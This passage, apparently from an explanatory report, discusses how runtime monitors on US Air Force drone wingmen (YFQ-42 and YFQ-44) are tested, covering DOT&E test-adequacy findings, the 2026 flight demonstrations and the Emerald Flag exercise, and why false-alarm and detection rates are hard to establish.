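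Programmes often fall short of such guidance. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in only 16 of the 26 system evaluations it reported for fiscal year 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limits it found include unrealistic conditions on test ranges, safety restrictions, and networks that cyber testers were not allowed to touch. These limits most affect live interference and red-team tests. DOT&E also lists cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum among the gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test.

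### The drone wingmen in autumn 2026

The US Air Force is testing two types of drone wingman, General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Anduril's YFQ-44. In October, Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the service had demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight. In November, drone wingmen using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range for the first time, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). In early December, a YFQ-42 launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026). Opening the bay changes the airflow and releasing the missile reduces the aircraft's weight, so a monitor based on the physics of flight has to allow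 for both.

*USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two drones of each type then flew about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres) from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Two Aviation Week articles also cover the exercise. *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* links it to progress in autonomy software, and *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls these the drones' largest evaluations so far. Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said the Air Force wanted to learn whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked, and to build trust in the drones.

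The Air Force has not published how well the drones' monitors performed in these evaluations, including their detection rates, false-alarm rates and times to detection. DOT&E's latest annual report has no chapter on the drone wingmen, and it covers a year that ended before the autumn flights.

Even complete results from the exercise would provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate. If each of the four drones flew 20 hours without a false alarm, the 80 hours would support only the claim that false alarms occur no more than once every 27 hours. The results could be more useful for judging whether the monitors cope with crowded airspace and busy radio links, which simulators reproduce poorly.

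Much better evidence could come after the drones enter service. Trevithick and Altman report that the Air Force has ordered both types into production and wants at least 500 drone wingmen by 2032. If each flew 300 hours a year, the fleet would collect about 3,000 hours a week. Ordinary flights could establish the false-alarm rate within weeks if somebody investigated every alarm, but not the detection rate, because operators might never learn of an attack that the monitor missed. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends continued monitoring and red-team attacks after a system enters service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.
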